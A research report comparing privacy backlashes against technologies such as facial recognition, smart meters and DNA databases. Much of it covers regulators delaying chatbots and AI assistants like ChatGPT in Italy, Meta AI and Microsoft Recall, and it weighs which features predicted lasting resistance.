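New Orleans police used facial recognition for years when the city did not allow it, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The city's 2022 rules still forbade live scanning, but for two years officers quietly received automatic alerts from Project NOLA, a private camera network run by a former detective (Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation*). In 2025 a council member proposed legalising the alerts, then withdrew the plan. Police had suspended the alerts by then, but emails show that officers were still sending photographs to the network's founder in November 2025, which the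 ACLU considers a breach of city law.

City and state bans don't bind federal agencies, and immigration officers now have a phone app that identifies people by their faces. In September 2026 five members of Congress reintroduced a bill to stop federal agencies from acquiring facial recognition technology and to withhold some grants from states that do not ban it. Earlier versions, starting in 2020, never came to a vote.

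### The companies' withdrawals

Three companies announced limits on facial recognition within days of one another in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its product, Rekognition, and extended it indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until a national law regulated the technology.

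These decisions had little effect on the police, because most forces bought from specialists such as NEC, a Japanese company that supplies the Met, or Clearview AI, an American start-up that built its database by copying billions of photographs from the web. Clearview told the BBC in 2023 that it had run nearly a million searches for American police. The pauses also had limits. In 2023 IBM signed a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometrics system for the British Home Office that included face matching.

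In November 2021, Facebook announced that it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people and stop recognising users in photographs. More than a third of its daily users had chosen to have the feature on, so lack of demand does not explain the decision. The company cited public concern and unclear rules. It had also just agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under a 2008 Illinois law, which requires companies to get written consent before collecting face data and lets individuals sue. In 2024 it paid Texas $1.4 billion over the same feature. Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void* (2025) counts 23 states that have passed or expanded laws against the mass collection of biometric data.

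Facebook's owner, Meta, has since brought back face matching for narrower purposes. In October 2024 it began comparing faces in suspicious advertisements with celebrities' profile pictures to catch scams, and testing video selfies to help locked-out users recover their accounts. In 2025 it extended both measures to Britain and the EU. Meta says it deletes the face data after each comparison. It has not resumed automatically naming people in photographs, and in June 2026 it removed the code for a similar feature in its glasses.

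### Britain's expansion

Britain had organised opposition too, but its local objectors had no veto. The council of Newham, in east London, passed a motion in January 2023 against live facial recognition in the borough. The Met has scanned crowds there 31 times since, according to Garbett. This table uses Garbett's counts up to 2025 and the total from the Met's log for 2026.

| Year | Live scanning deployments by the Met |
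|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 |
| 2021 | 0 |
| 2022 | 6 |
| 2023 | 23 |
| 2024 | 180 |
| 2025 | 231 |
| 2026 (January to August) | 240 |

The courts could block police use of facial recognition, and did so once. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had scanned crowds unlawfully, partly because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force rewrote its rules and resumed scanning in 2022. In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson, a volunteer with a group that works against knife crime. Officers held him for 30 minutes until a photograph of his passport convinced them of the mistake. He took the Met to the High Court, which upheld the force's use of the technology in 2026 (Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*).

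In 2025 the Met made 1,130 arrests after live alerts and stopped another 925 people without taking further action. The force counted only 12 false alerts among more than three million faces that year, so most of those 925 people were correctly identified. Many people are on the watchlist because of court orders, and officers let them go after a check.

Other trials did worse. Railway police in London spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, which produced one false match and led to no arrests (Liang, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, 2026). Essex Police paused its live scanning after finding risks of inaccuracy and bias (ICO, *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026).

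Retrospective searches attract less protest than live scanning, although police run more than 25,000 a month on the national database alone. Campaigners have concentrated on cameras in the street, which people can see. The ICO audited five forces and found that they complied with data protection law better in live scanning than in retrospective searches (Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*).

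Police use is still spreading. Ten forces had tried live scanning by December 2025, and in summer 2026 the home secretary told a Lords committee that around 18 of the 43 forces were using it in some form (Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*). In November 2026 the Met began a trial in which 100 officers check faces with handheld devices, which the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) condemned as intrusive scanning without consent.

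That month the government also announced a law specific to facial recognition, a code of practice for shops and other businesses, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against police forces that break the rules (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). It is paying to triple the number of scanning vans. Ministers have said the existing patchwork of laws does not give police enough confidence to use the technology on a much larger scale, so the new safeguards are partly meant to increase its use.

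### The European Union's limits

The EU's AI Act has banned most live scanning by police in public places since 2 February 2025. The European Parliament had voted in 2023 for a complete ban, but national governments wanted exceptions, and the final law has three:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
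- finding suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country that wants to use these exceptions must first pass its own law. Police then need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use, though in an emergency they can start scanning and apply for approval within 24 hours. The Met's routine deployments at crime hotspots, where theft is the most common reason for arrest, would not qualify for the exceptions.

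The Act classes retrospective searches as high-risk rather than banning them, with approval and record-keeping rules that start later than the ban. It also forbids companies to build face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the web, as Clearview did, or from security cameras. In March 2025 Hungary let police use facial recognition to identify people attending banned events, including Budapest Pride, although campaigners argued that this broke the Act.

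### Effects on crime

No published study appears to measure how a ban affected crime or the number of police searches. The closest evidence is a comparison of 268 American cities in the journal *Cities* (2024), whose police forces adopted facial recognition at different times between 1997 and 2020. Homicide and other serious violence fell after adoption, relative to cities without it. That suggests a ban could lead to more serious violence, but forces that buy new software early may also improve in other ways, and the data end in 2020, when even San Francisco's ban was less than two years old.

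The Metropolitan Police fixed live facial recognition cameras to lampposts in Croydon, south London, for six months from October 2025. Officers made 173 arrests in 24 operations, and the Met says crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent from a year earlier (Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*). Without a comparison to a similar area that had no cameras, we can't tell how much of that fall the cameras caused.

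### How much the backlash changed

The backlash's effect on government use depends on the kind of search. American police have hardly used live scanning openly since San Francisco's ban. In 2025 New Orleans considered formally allowing it, which would have made it the first American city to do so. British police had similar software and far fewer legal obstacles, and the Met went from 3 deployments to 231 in five years. Judging by that comparison, the backlash has delayed routine live scanning in the United States by at least two or three years, and perhaps indefinitely. In Britain it probably delayed police use by between a few months and two years, though the pandemic would have emptied the streets for much of that time anyway.

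The backlash had a larger effect on company products. Without the lawsuits and criticism, Facebook would very likely still use facial recognition for photo tagging. No large technology company now lets the public identify a stranger from a photograph. Smaller firms sell that service, so the backlash limited this use but did not eliminate it. Face matching that people choose to use, such as for unlocking a phone, kept spreading.

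The total number of searches has probably changed very little. Nobody publishes an American total, but the cities that kept their bans have roughly 5 million residents, or about 1.5 percent of the population. Even if their police would otherwise have searched at twice the national rate, the bans would have removed only about 3 percent of local police searches, and less where officers asked another force for help. State warrant rules may have prevented more, but there are no figures. In Britain, the backlash has had no visible effect on the number of retrospective searches, which was about 300,000 a year on the national database by late 2025.

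## Chatbots and AI assistants held back over privacy

Chatbots, like facial recognition, affect people who never agreed to take part, because companies train them on enormous amounts of web text, much of it about identifiable people. Users also type in things they would never post publicly. Since 2023, privacy objections have delayed several well-known AI products by four weeks to eleven months, usually in one country or in the European Union. Most of the companies changed their products and then launched them. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, was still blocked in Italy more than a year after the regulator acted.

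### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 20 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, received a report of a breach affecting users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. On 31 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government (The Decoder, 2023), and OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

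The two sides met by video on 5 April. Six days later the regulator set nine conditions in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT;
- show users that notice before they registered or returned;
- let people in Italy object to the use of their data, whether or not they used the service;
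- let them correct false statements about themselves, or have the data deleted if correction was technically impossible;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest", which allows some uses of data without consent;
- give users an easy way to object to training on their own chats, if it chose legitimate interest;
- ask Italian users their age and turn away minors.

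The other two were a publicity campaign and a plan for proper age verification. None of the nine required OpenAI to delete its training data or retrain its model, and the first age check relied on the age users typed in, so OpenAI could comply quickly. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 28 days after the ban and two days before the deadline (Fortune, 2023).

The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) criticizes enforcement of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but credits the ban with real changes to the product. OpenAI made those changes within weeks of the order, which supports this conclusion.

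In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, almost entirely on one procedural point, according to PPC Land (2026). In July 2026 the Garante fined Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, 158,000 euros over weak privacy notices and poor protection of minors, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. The Radiocor article does not mention any suspension of the service.

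### What Italian programmers did without ChatGPT

OpenAI published no Italian user numbers for those weeks, so the best evidence of the ban's effects comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and every public change is recorded. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 1,800 GitHub users in Italy with about 6,400 in Austria and France. Their difference-in-differences design subtracts the change in the comparison countries from the change in Italy, which cancels out anything that affected all three countries equally.

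They found that, among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a software release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points during the first two working days of the ban, 3 and 4 April. That was about half of the 2.4 percent average. They found no significant effect over the next three working days.

The halving was small in absolute terms, at about a dozen fewer people publishing a release each day among the sample's roughly 960 Italians with a listed organisation. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and no measure changed significantly among users without a listed organisation.

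Italians also looked for ways around the block. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country. On 3 April, Google's index of searches about VPNs was 52.2 points higher in Italy than a model based on other EU countries predicted, and it averaged 20.6 points higher over the week. Ordinary use of Tor, a free network that hides where a connection comes from, barely changed, but the number of people using Tor "bridges", which are harder for firewalls to detect, rose by about 9 percent. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that programmers lost time finding a workaround and then carried on as before. That fits the dates, but the search and Tor data cover all Italian internet users, so they can't show what programmers did.

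Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), and the main result changed. The new study covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at the first four working days. The ban had no significant overall effect on output, although Italian users closed fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to be active in the first two working days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing these programmers down. The 50 percent drop comes from the superseded paper and is based on a narrow measure.

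A longer study found the opposite for beginners. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Italian output, measured by new projects, code changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4 percent during the ban, then returned to its earlier level. Output among the newest 25 percent of users fell by 15.2 percent and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. More experienced users showed no significant change.

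Kreitmeir and Raschky mostly recorded whether a user did anything on a given day, in a week that ended with Good Friday, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much people did over a month. The longer study is the better guide to the ban's effect on output, which was clearly lower only in the first week and somewhat lower in the fourth.

Italians had few other chatbots to use. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude among the tools still available, but according to the launch dates Bonabi and colleagues give, neither had launched in Europe. GitHub Copilot, a paid code-completion tool, still worked.

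### Google's Bard

Google opened Bard, its first rival to ChatGPT, to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and to about 180 countries in May, but not to the EU. It planned an EU launch for mid-June, but delayed it after Ireland's Data Protection Commission said Google had not given it enough information. The commission supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin. Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July, with clearer privacy notices and more user control over how Google used conversations.

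The dispute with the regulator therefore delayed the European launch by about four weeks. That launch came 16 weeks after the first one, and some of that gap may reflect caution about EU law before any regulator objected.

For comparison, Anthropic opened Claude to the public in the United States and Britain in July 2023 and launched it in Europe ten months later, in May 2024, without a public dispute with a privacy regulator. A young company with limited staff and computing capacity may simply have put its larger markets first.

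### Meta's assistant and its training data

Meta launched its assistant, Meta AI, in the United States in September 2023, India in June 2024, Britain that October and the EU in March 2025, according to Euronews (2025). In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission that it wanted to train its models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts from across the EU. The regulator raised concerns, and Meta paused the training in June, according to the regulator's *DPC statement on Meta AI*. Meta also postponed the assistant's European launch as a result. It called the outcome a "step backwards for European innovation", according to Silicon Republic's *Meta AI coming to Europe months on from DPC request*.

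The assistant that Meta launched in 41 European countries in March 2025 offered only text and did not use a model trained on European users' data, according to ITdaily's *Meta AI finally comes to Europe, but with limited functions*. Meta could probably have launched without that data in mid-2024, so it is hard to blame the regulator for the whole nine-month wait. Meta apparently preferred to wait, perhaps because a weaker product would have made a poor first impression, or because a delay put pressure on regulators.

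Britain's data protection law is almost the same as the EU's, and the British regulator had also asked Meta to pause training, yet British users got the assistant five months earlier. So at least five months of the EU delay came from how EU authorities and Meta dealt with each other, rather than from the wording of the law.

The training began on 27 May 2025, after a pause of nearly a year, according to Goodwin's *Training of Meta's AI Systems* (2025). During the pause, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion that would apply across the EU, which the board adopted in December 2024. Meta added clearer notices, an easier way to object, steps to remove identifying details from the data and filters on the model's output. The regulator required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well these measures worked, according to Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report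 to DPC on AI-model training* (2025).

Users who objected still had to opt out. The Icelandic government warned them to act quickly and said that Meta would use existing public posts as well as new ones (Ísland.is, *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence using Europeans’ personal data*, 2025). Judging by GEDmatch and the Icelandic health database, most people probably stayed with the default.

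X, the social network formerly called Twitter, gave up more. In August 2024 the Irish regulator went to the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended that September. The dispute concerned the training data, and Grok remained available.

### Microsoft's Recall

Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for its new Copilot+ PCs, on 20 May 2024. It saves a picture of the screen every few seconds so that users can find something they saw weeks earlier by describing it. The pictures stay on the computer, but security researchers found that an early version kept the text it extracted from them in an unencrypted database, which an intruder could have copied.

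The outcry was immediate. On 7 June, before the planned release on 18 June, Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* announced that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on. Users would also have to confirm their identity by face, fingerprint or PIN to see their history, and Microsoft would encrypt the database. Days later, Microsoft dropped the June release date.

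Volunteers began testing Microsoft's Recall feature in November 2024, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft finally launches the controversial Recall feature after a long delay* (2025). It went on general release on 25 April 2025, although Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025) still labelled it a preview.

Microsoft released Recall ten months after the planned date. Objections over privacy and security caused nearly all of the delay, since Microsoft had been days from release and then rebuilt the parts that critics had attacked. Some of the delay was testing that Microsoft would normally have done. Two less controversial features, an improved Windows search and a tool called Click to Do, came out in the same update, so Recall might have waited a few months for them even with fewer critics.

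Recall is a good example of Henwood's view that protest improves products, because Microsoft made the changes before most people could use it. Recall may also end up with fewer users than Microsoft intended. Microsoft has not published how many people have turned it on, but the share is probably small, as it was at GEDmatch. Recall can still save messages from people who never chose to use it. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began blocking Recall by default from capturing its windows.

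### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. On 30 January the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The ban was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, which blames the company's failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements. OpenAI, by contrast, had offered to meet the Garante within three days of its own ban and restored its service within four weeks.

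South Korea's privacy regulator got a more typical result. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025 and resumed them in late April, about ten weeks later, after changing its privacy policy. People who already had the app could keep using it.

Australia, Taiwan and several American states banned DeepSeek from government devices. These bans were motivated as much by fear of the Chinese state as by privacy concerns, and they don't cover the public. The blocks apply to DeepSeek's own service, but its models are free to download, so an Italian company can run one on its own computers without sending data to China.

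### Chat logs and workplace bans

In May 2025 an American court hearing the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises. The obligation to keep new logs ended that September. The order delayed no product, and ChatGPT's worldwide use kept growing while it was in force. As in Singapore's contact-tracing dispute, a breach of earlier assurances had no visible effect on adoption.

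Employers imposed many of the earliest bans. JPMorgan restricted ChatGPT in February 2023, and Samsung banned such tools on company devices that May after staff pasted in confidential source code. Most of these restrictions were meant to protect trade secrets, so they fall outside privacy backlash as defined here, and they were often temporary. By the summer of 2024 JPMorgan was giving tens of thousands of employees its own assistant, built on models from OpenAI and others. Its staff had waited about a year and a half, longer than any completed delay by a privacy regulator, but they could still use ChatGPT at home.

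### Delays with other causes

Companies often blame "regulation" for a late European launch without saying which rules they mean. Apple, however, cited the Digital Markets Act when it withheld its AI features from iPhones in the EU in 2024. The act is a competition law that requires the largest platforms to open up to rivals. Apple argued that the law could force it to weaken users' privacy, but no privacy regulator had blocked the features. They arrived in the EU about five months after their American release.

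Competition law can also bring a chatbot back. ChatGPT left WhatsApp in January 2026, when Meta barred rival general-purpose chatbots from the service. OpenAI announced ChatGPT's return to WhatsApp in the EU that July, after competition authorities intervened (Pulcini, 2026, *ChatGPT di nuovo su WhatsApp in UE*).

Shortages of computing capacity have also caused delays. In November 2023 OpenAI stopped accepting new paying subscribers for about a month because it could not keep up with demand. The pause lasted about as long as the Italian ban and applied worldwide.

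### How long the privacy delays lasted

The table counts from the planned date, or from the start of a block if the product was already available.

| Product and place | Planned date or start of block | Available | Delay | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | 31 March 2023 | 28 April 2023 | 4 weeks | Notices, right to object, age check |
| Bard, EU | Mid-June 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 4 weeks | Notices, more control over data |
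| DeepSeek downloads, South Korea | February 2025 | April 2025 | 10 weeks | New privacy policy |
| Meta AI, EU | Mid-2024 | March 2025 | 9 months | Text only, no European training data |
| Recall, worldwide | 18 June 2024 | 25 April 2025 | 10 months | Opt-in, encryption, identity check |
| Meta's training, EU | June 2024 | 27 May 2025 | 11 months | Notices, easier objection, filters |
| DeepSeek, Italy | 30 January 2025 | Still blocked in March 2026 | Over 13 months | None |

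The completed delays lasted one to three months when the company only had to add notices and controls, and nine to eleven months when it had to rebuild the product or wait for regulators to agree on a legal question. The longer figures are upper limits on the effect of privacy objections, since Meta chose to hold back its assistant and Recall needed testing anyway. Public outcry was the main cause of Recall's delay. Regulators caused the others, sometimes after complaints from campaigners.

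There is little sign that the companies permanently lost users. Italian programmers' output was back to normal within four weeks of ChatGPT's return, except among beginners, and many people had looked for a way around the ban. The output figures are indirect evidence because they come from GitHub data, which cover what people produced but not which tools they used. For Bard and Meta AI, the people affected had never been users, and nobody has measured how many chose a rival while they waited.

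DeepSeek has probably lost Italian users, but most of them could switch to another chatbot. When Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, users had almost nothing to switch to, so overall chatbot use briefly fell. Now that there are many rivals, blocking one company can do it lasting damage while hardly changing how many people use AI.

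## What the cases share, and which features went with lasting resistance

Privacy objections usually delayed chatbots by less than a year. They delayed Dutch smart meters by two to three years, and Iceland never built its health database. The table compares all seven cases. DNA databases and facial recognition have several rows because the backlash affected their uses very differently.

| Case | Main effect | Estimated delay | Share who refused | Rival causes | Confidence |
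|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFID tags in shops | Redesign | 0–2 years, probably under 1 | Unknown | Price and reliability of tags | Medium |
| Smart meters, Netherlands | Delay and redesign | 2–3 years | About 10% in 2017; 2% more switched off remote reading | Doubtful energy savings | Fairly high |
| Camera glasses | Delay | 0–2 years, probably under 1 | Unknown | Price, appearance, lack of a use | Low |
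| Police DNA database, England and Wales | Redesign, lower ceiling | None | No right to refuse | Few | High |
| Iceland's health database | Cancellation | Never built | 7% | Company's finances and strategy | Medium |
| Police searches of GEDmatch | Lower ceiling | 1–2 years | 86% had not opted in after six months | Inertia | Medium |
| Contact-tracing apps | Redesign; Norway's first app cancelled | 0–6 months | At most 17% over privacy (Ireland) | Little personal benefit | Low |
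| Live facial recognition, US police | Delay, perhaps a lower ceiling | At least 2–3 years | No right to refuse | Unreliable software, the pandemic | Medium |
| Facebook's photo tagging | Cancellation | Off since 2021 | Under two-thirds had it off | Few | Fairly high |
| Chatbots and AI assistants | Delay and redesign | 1–11 months; DeepSeek longer in Italy | Unknown | Companies' own choices, unfinished testing | High on dates, medium on causes |

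Three of the seven cases (smart meters, DNA databases and facial recognition) involved a serious backlash, meaning one that probably caused more than a year's delay or permanently ended a large use that was already running. That count is debatable, because face recognition has been missing from camera glasses for 13 years, and treating that as a separate use would make four.

### Testing the predictors

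A good predictor of serious effects should be present in the six serious rows (meters, the three DNA rows and the two facial recognition rows) and absent from the other four. None of the eight candidate features fits all ten rows. By a rough count, five of them each fit seven: compulsion, a veto point that objectors had a legal right to use, harm to bystanders, benefit going to an institution, and use of the data beyond its original purpose. Visibility, a ready substitute and a concrete scandal each fit fewer.

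**Compulsion** was present in some cases but not others. Dutch households faced fines for refusing a smart meter, suspects could not refuse a DNA sample, and nobody can opt out of a police camera in the street. But Icelanders could opt out of the health database, GEDmatch's users had joined voluntarily, and Facebook's users could switch tagging off. Compulsion also affects politicians and individuals in opposite ways. It kept the Dutch meter bills from passing the Senate, while Singapore's check-in rule pushed uptake of its tracing app above 80 percent.

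Governments can sometimes drop compulsion at little cost. Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Voorzienings- en leveringszekerheid energie* (2014) explains why the Dutch minister kept the right to refuse a smart meter. Consultants had calculated that abolishing the right would cost 29 million euros if 2 percent of people refused, because grid operators would have to install meters that those people would then have switched off.

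Dutch senators, the European Court of Human Rights and Iceland's Supreme Court each had **the power to stop or overturn a scheme**, and all of them applied existing privacy rights. Campaigners against RFID tags and Google Glass had no such body to turn to. But GEDmatch changed its rules without being ordered to, and regulators in Norway and Italy used their powers without causing a long delay. The length of the delay seems to depend on what it takes to satisfy the objection. OpenAI had to write notices and add controls, whereas British police had to give up 1.77 million profiles.

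A legal right does little unless an institution applies it before the rollout. In 1972, Californians adopted a constitutional right to privacy that covers companies as well as the government (Ozer, 2025, *Putting People Power into US Privacy Law*). Ozer, who founded the technology programme at the ACLU of Northern California, calls it the last truly comprehensive privacy law in the United States. Later laws mostly require companies to notify people and offer them a choice. Despite the constitutional right, California's smart meter rollout went ahead, and residents had to pay a fee to opt out.

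**Harm to bystanders** was present in the DNA and facial recognition cases, but also in the cases of camera glasses and chatbots, which recovered quickly. Camera glasses film strangers, and companies trained chatbots on text about people who had never agreed to it. Smart meters met serious resistance without affecting bystanders much.

Lasting resistance may depend more on whether a technology identifies people than on whether it records them. Facebook's tagging, GEDmatch searches, live scanning and police DNA profiles all let somebody identify a person who did not volunteer for it, and Iceland's judges worried that researchers could identify patients from their records. Only the smart meter case does not fit. But this idea came from looking at these ten cases, so a good fit is expected, and the idea needs testing on other technologies.

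People have little reason to cooperate with a technology that mainly benefits an institution, and tracing apps probably lost users for this reason. But this matters only when the technology needs people's cooperation. Shops could put RFID tags on clothes without asking customers, so the technology spread anyway.

Dutch refusals of smart meters fit the same pattern on a small scale. RVO's *Marktbarometer Aanbieding Slimme Meters* (2021) reports that 8 percent of 2,098 households offered a smart meter had refused it when surveyed in 2020. Their main reasons were satisfaction with the old meter (17 percent), drawbacks for owners of solar panels (15 percent), seeing no use for the new one (13 percent) and press reports that it was unreliable (11 percent). Privacy was not among these main reasons. The exact percentages are uncertain because only about 170 households had refused.

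Weak benefits also make a privacy objection harder to answer. A text published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer) from its debate on the meter bills lists information that senators had but the lower house had lacked. The list includes the privacy report, new cost-benefit studies and the minister's admission that the expected fall in energy prices and the 2 percent energy saving were both uncertain. The right to privacy allows an intrusion only if the benefits are in proportion, so doubts about the savings strengthened the legal case against the meters. Some of the Dutch delay therefore came from doubts about value for money, which makes the estimate in the table a little less secure.

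**Use beyond the original purpose.** GEDmatch's hobbyists learned that police were searching their family trees, Meta wanted to train its models on old posts, and Singapore's police could obtain contact-tracing data. All three disputes led to new rules or a long pause, but Singapore's app did not lose users. Reuse of data predicts redesign better than it predicts lower adoption, and it does not explain the resistance to smart meters.

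Visibility probably affects how soon people object to a technology more than how strongly they feel. Strangers could recognise Google Glass, and in Britain live facial recognition attracts more protest than searches of stored photographs. But people also objected to Iceland's planned database, which would have been invisible, and to age inference, in which a website estimates users' ages from what they watch or how they write. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) reports strong public opposition to age inference, partly because the monitoring happens behind the scenes. Some of the evidence comes from focus groups, where someone had to describe the method to participants first.

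**A ready substitute.** A substitute makes it easier to give up a product. Metro had barcodes, deCODE had volunteers, and schools that left inBloom had commercial suppliers. This feature therefore fits the cancellations fairly well, but camera glasses also had an obvious substitute, the phone. Abandoning one product may hardly reduce the total data that companies collect.

Scandals seem to affect timing more than outcomes. The Dutch Senate acted without one, and Iceland's database held no records to leak. ChatGPT had a data breach, but Italy's ban that followed lasted only four weeks.

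### The intention gap

Opinion polls don't predict adoption much better, because people often don't do what they tell pollsters. Most Californians who had asked for a delay ended up with a smart meter, and Germany's app reached about half the uptake that earlier surveys suggested. In both cases, more people ended up with the default than their stated preferences suggested.

PG&E's experience shows how much of this is inertia. According to Greentech Media's *Smart Meter Opt-Out*, the company had expected 150,000 customers to opt out, about ten times as many as did in the first two months. Fewer than a third of the 92,000 people on its delay list had replied. About 6,800 of them called to ask for a smart meter.

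Sacramento's utility had about 2,000 customers who objected strongly, according to slides published by the U.S. Department of Energy (2013). After staff gave them a good deal of personal attention, 1,700 accepted a smart meter and about 300, or 15 percent, kept an analogue one. That share is close to PG&E's figure of at most 16 percent. Utility Dive found the same pattern more widely, with most utilities in one sample reporting opt-outs of barely 1 percent of installations.

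Tracing apps showed the opposite gap between what people said and what they did, with more people accepting the idea than downloading the app. Garrett, White and colleagues (2021), in *The acceptability and uptake of smartphone tracking for COVID-19 in Australia*, asked people about three hypothetical systems before the national app came out. Between 62 and 70 percent found each one acceptable, although one would have tracked every mobile phone with no way to opt out. After the launch, 44 percent of a new sample said they had downloaded the real app. That share was probably too high, since the 6.5 million downloads by July 2020 equalled only about a third of Australian adults.

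Among Australians who never intended to download the app, 20 to 30 percent gave privacy as their main reason, more than gave any other. Battery use, distrust of the government and doubts that the app worked each accounted for 14 to 19 percent. People were more willing to require the app of others than to accept one themselves. While 67 percent wanted travellers arriving in Australia to use it, only 54 percent would download another country's app as a condition of entry.

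A German study, *Utilizing Health Behavior Change and Technology Acceptance Models to Predict the Adoption*, tested how well psychological models predict whether people intend to use the tracing app and whether they actually use it. The models explained 56 to 63 percent of the variation in intentions, but only 33 to 37 percent of the variation in use. Adding privacy concerns, the perceived threat of the virus and features of the app raised the share explained by just 5 percentage points.

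Timing is another source of error. *Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19* warned that its survey reached Italians near the peak of their epidemic, so their support for the app might fall along with infections. Privacy polls taken during a scandal have the same weakness.

The gap between opposing a technology and acting on that opposition is sometimes small. Most Icelanders who opposed the health database opted out, perhaps because doctors and scientists kept urging them to.

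### Juma on narrow benefits and wide risks

Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of technology policy at Harvard, examined the causes of resistance over a much longer period in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), which draws on nearly 600 years of controversies, from coffee to gene editing. He argues that people resist a technology more when they expect its benefits to go to a small group while its risks spread widely. In the World Economic Forum's *Why do people resist new technologies?*, he adds that resistance is stronger when the risks come soon and the benefits come late.

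Iceland's database fits the claim about narrow benefits well, because one company held the licence and the records covered the whole population. Dutch smart meters fit the claim about timing, since households would have given up their data immediately in return for uncertain savings. Tracing apps fit that first claim poorly, because their benefits were wide and they still met enough resistance to end Norway's first version.

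The wearer of camera glasses gets the benefits and everyone nearby bears the risk. Juma's rule correctly predicts that people will object, but sales still grew strongly. The rule is a better guide to where people will object than to how far adoption will fall, which depends more on whether the objectors can get a court, regulator or legislature to act.

Juma also thought that resistance typically comes from established industries and social orders that fear displacement, according to the newsletter of TWAS, the World Academy of Sciences. Mechanical refrigeration, for example, alarmed the ice trade. Fear of displacement explains little about privacy backlashes. Software vendors disliked inBloom, but parents, doctors, genealogists and civil liberties groups led most of the campaigns, and few of them had a competing business to protect.

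Juma is more convincing on why fears fade. In *When people become innovation's greatest threats* (The Conversation), he notes that Africans' early fears that mobile phones caused cancer waned as the benefits became clearer, while genetically modified crops remain contested. Chatbots are like the phones in this respect, since their users can see the benefit right away.

*The Political Reception of Innovations* offers a rival list of predictors. It uses a formal model to show when a ruling elite will take over an innovation, encourage it, limit it or block it. The answer depends on six features:

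- how easy the innovation is to copy;
- whether it competes with the elite's income;
- how broad its impact is;
- whether it depends on a location;
- whether people can conceal it;
- how large its fixed costs are.

Where a technology is installed, how easily it can be copied and whether its use can be hidden help to explain the privacy cases. A legislature can easily stop a known company from installing a meter in a known house. It is harder to stop police from quietly receiving alerts from a private camera network, as officers in New Orleans did for two years, or people from downloading DeepSeek's models.

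### Technologies that societies chose not to pursue

Some technologies have met much stronger resistance than any in the table. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. In each, somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated. Geoengineering, or deliberate intervention to cool the planet, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, but opposition from scientists and environmental groups has blocked the experiments it needs. Some countries gave up nuclear power worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Ethics boards have discouraged challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The group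 estimates that using them for Covid-19 could have saved 100,000 to 1 million lives.

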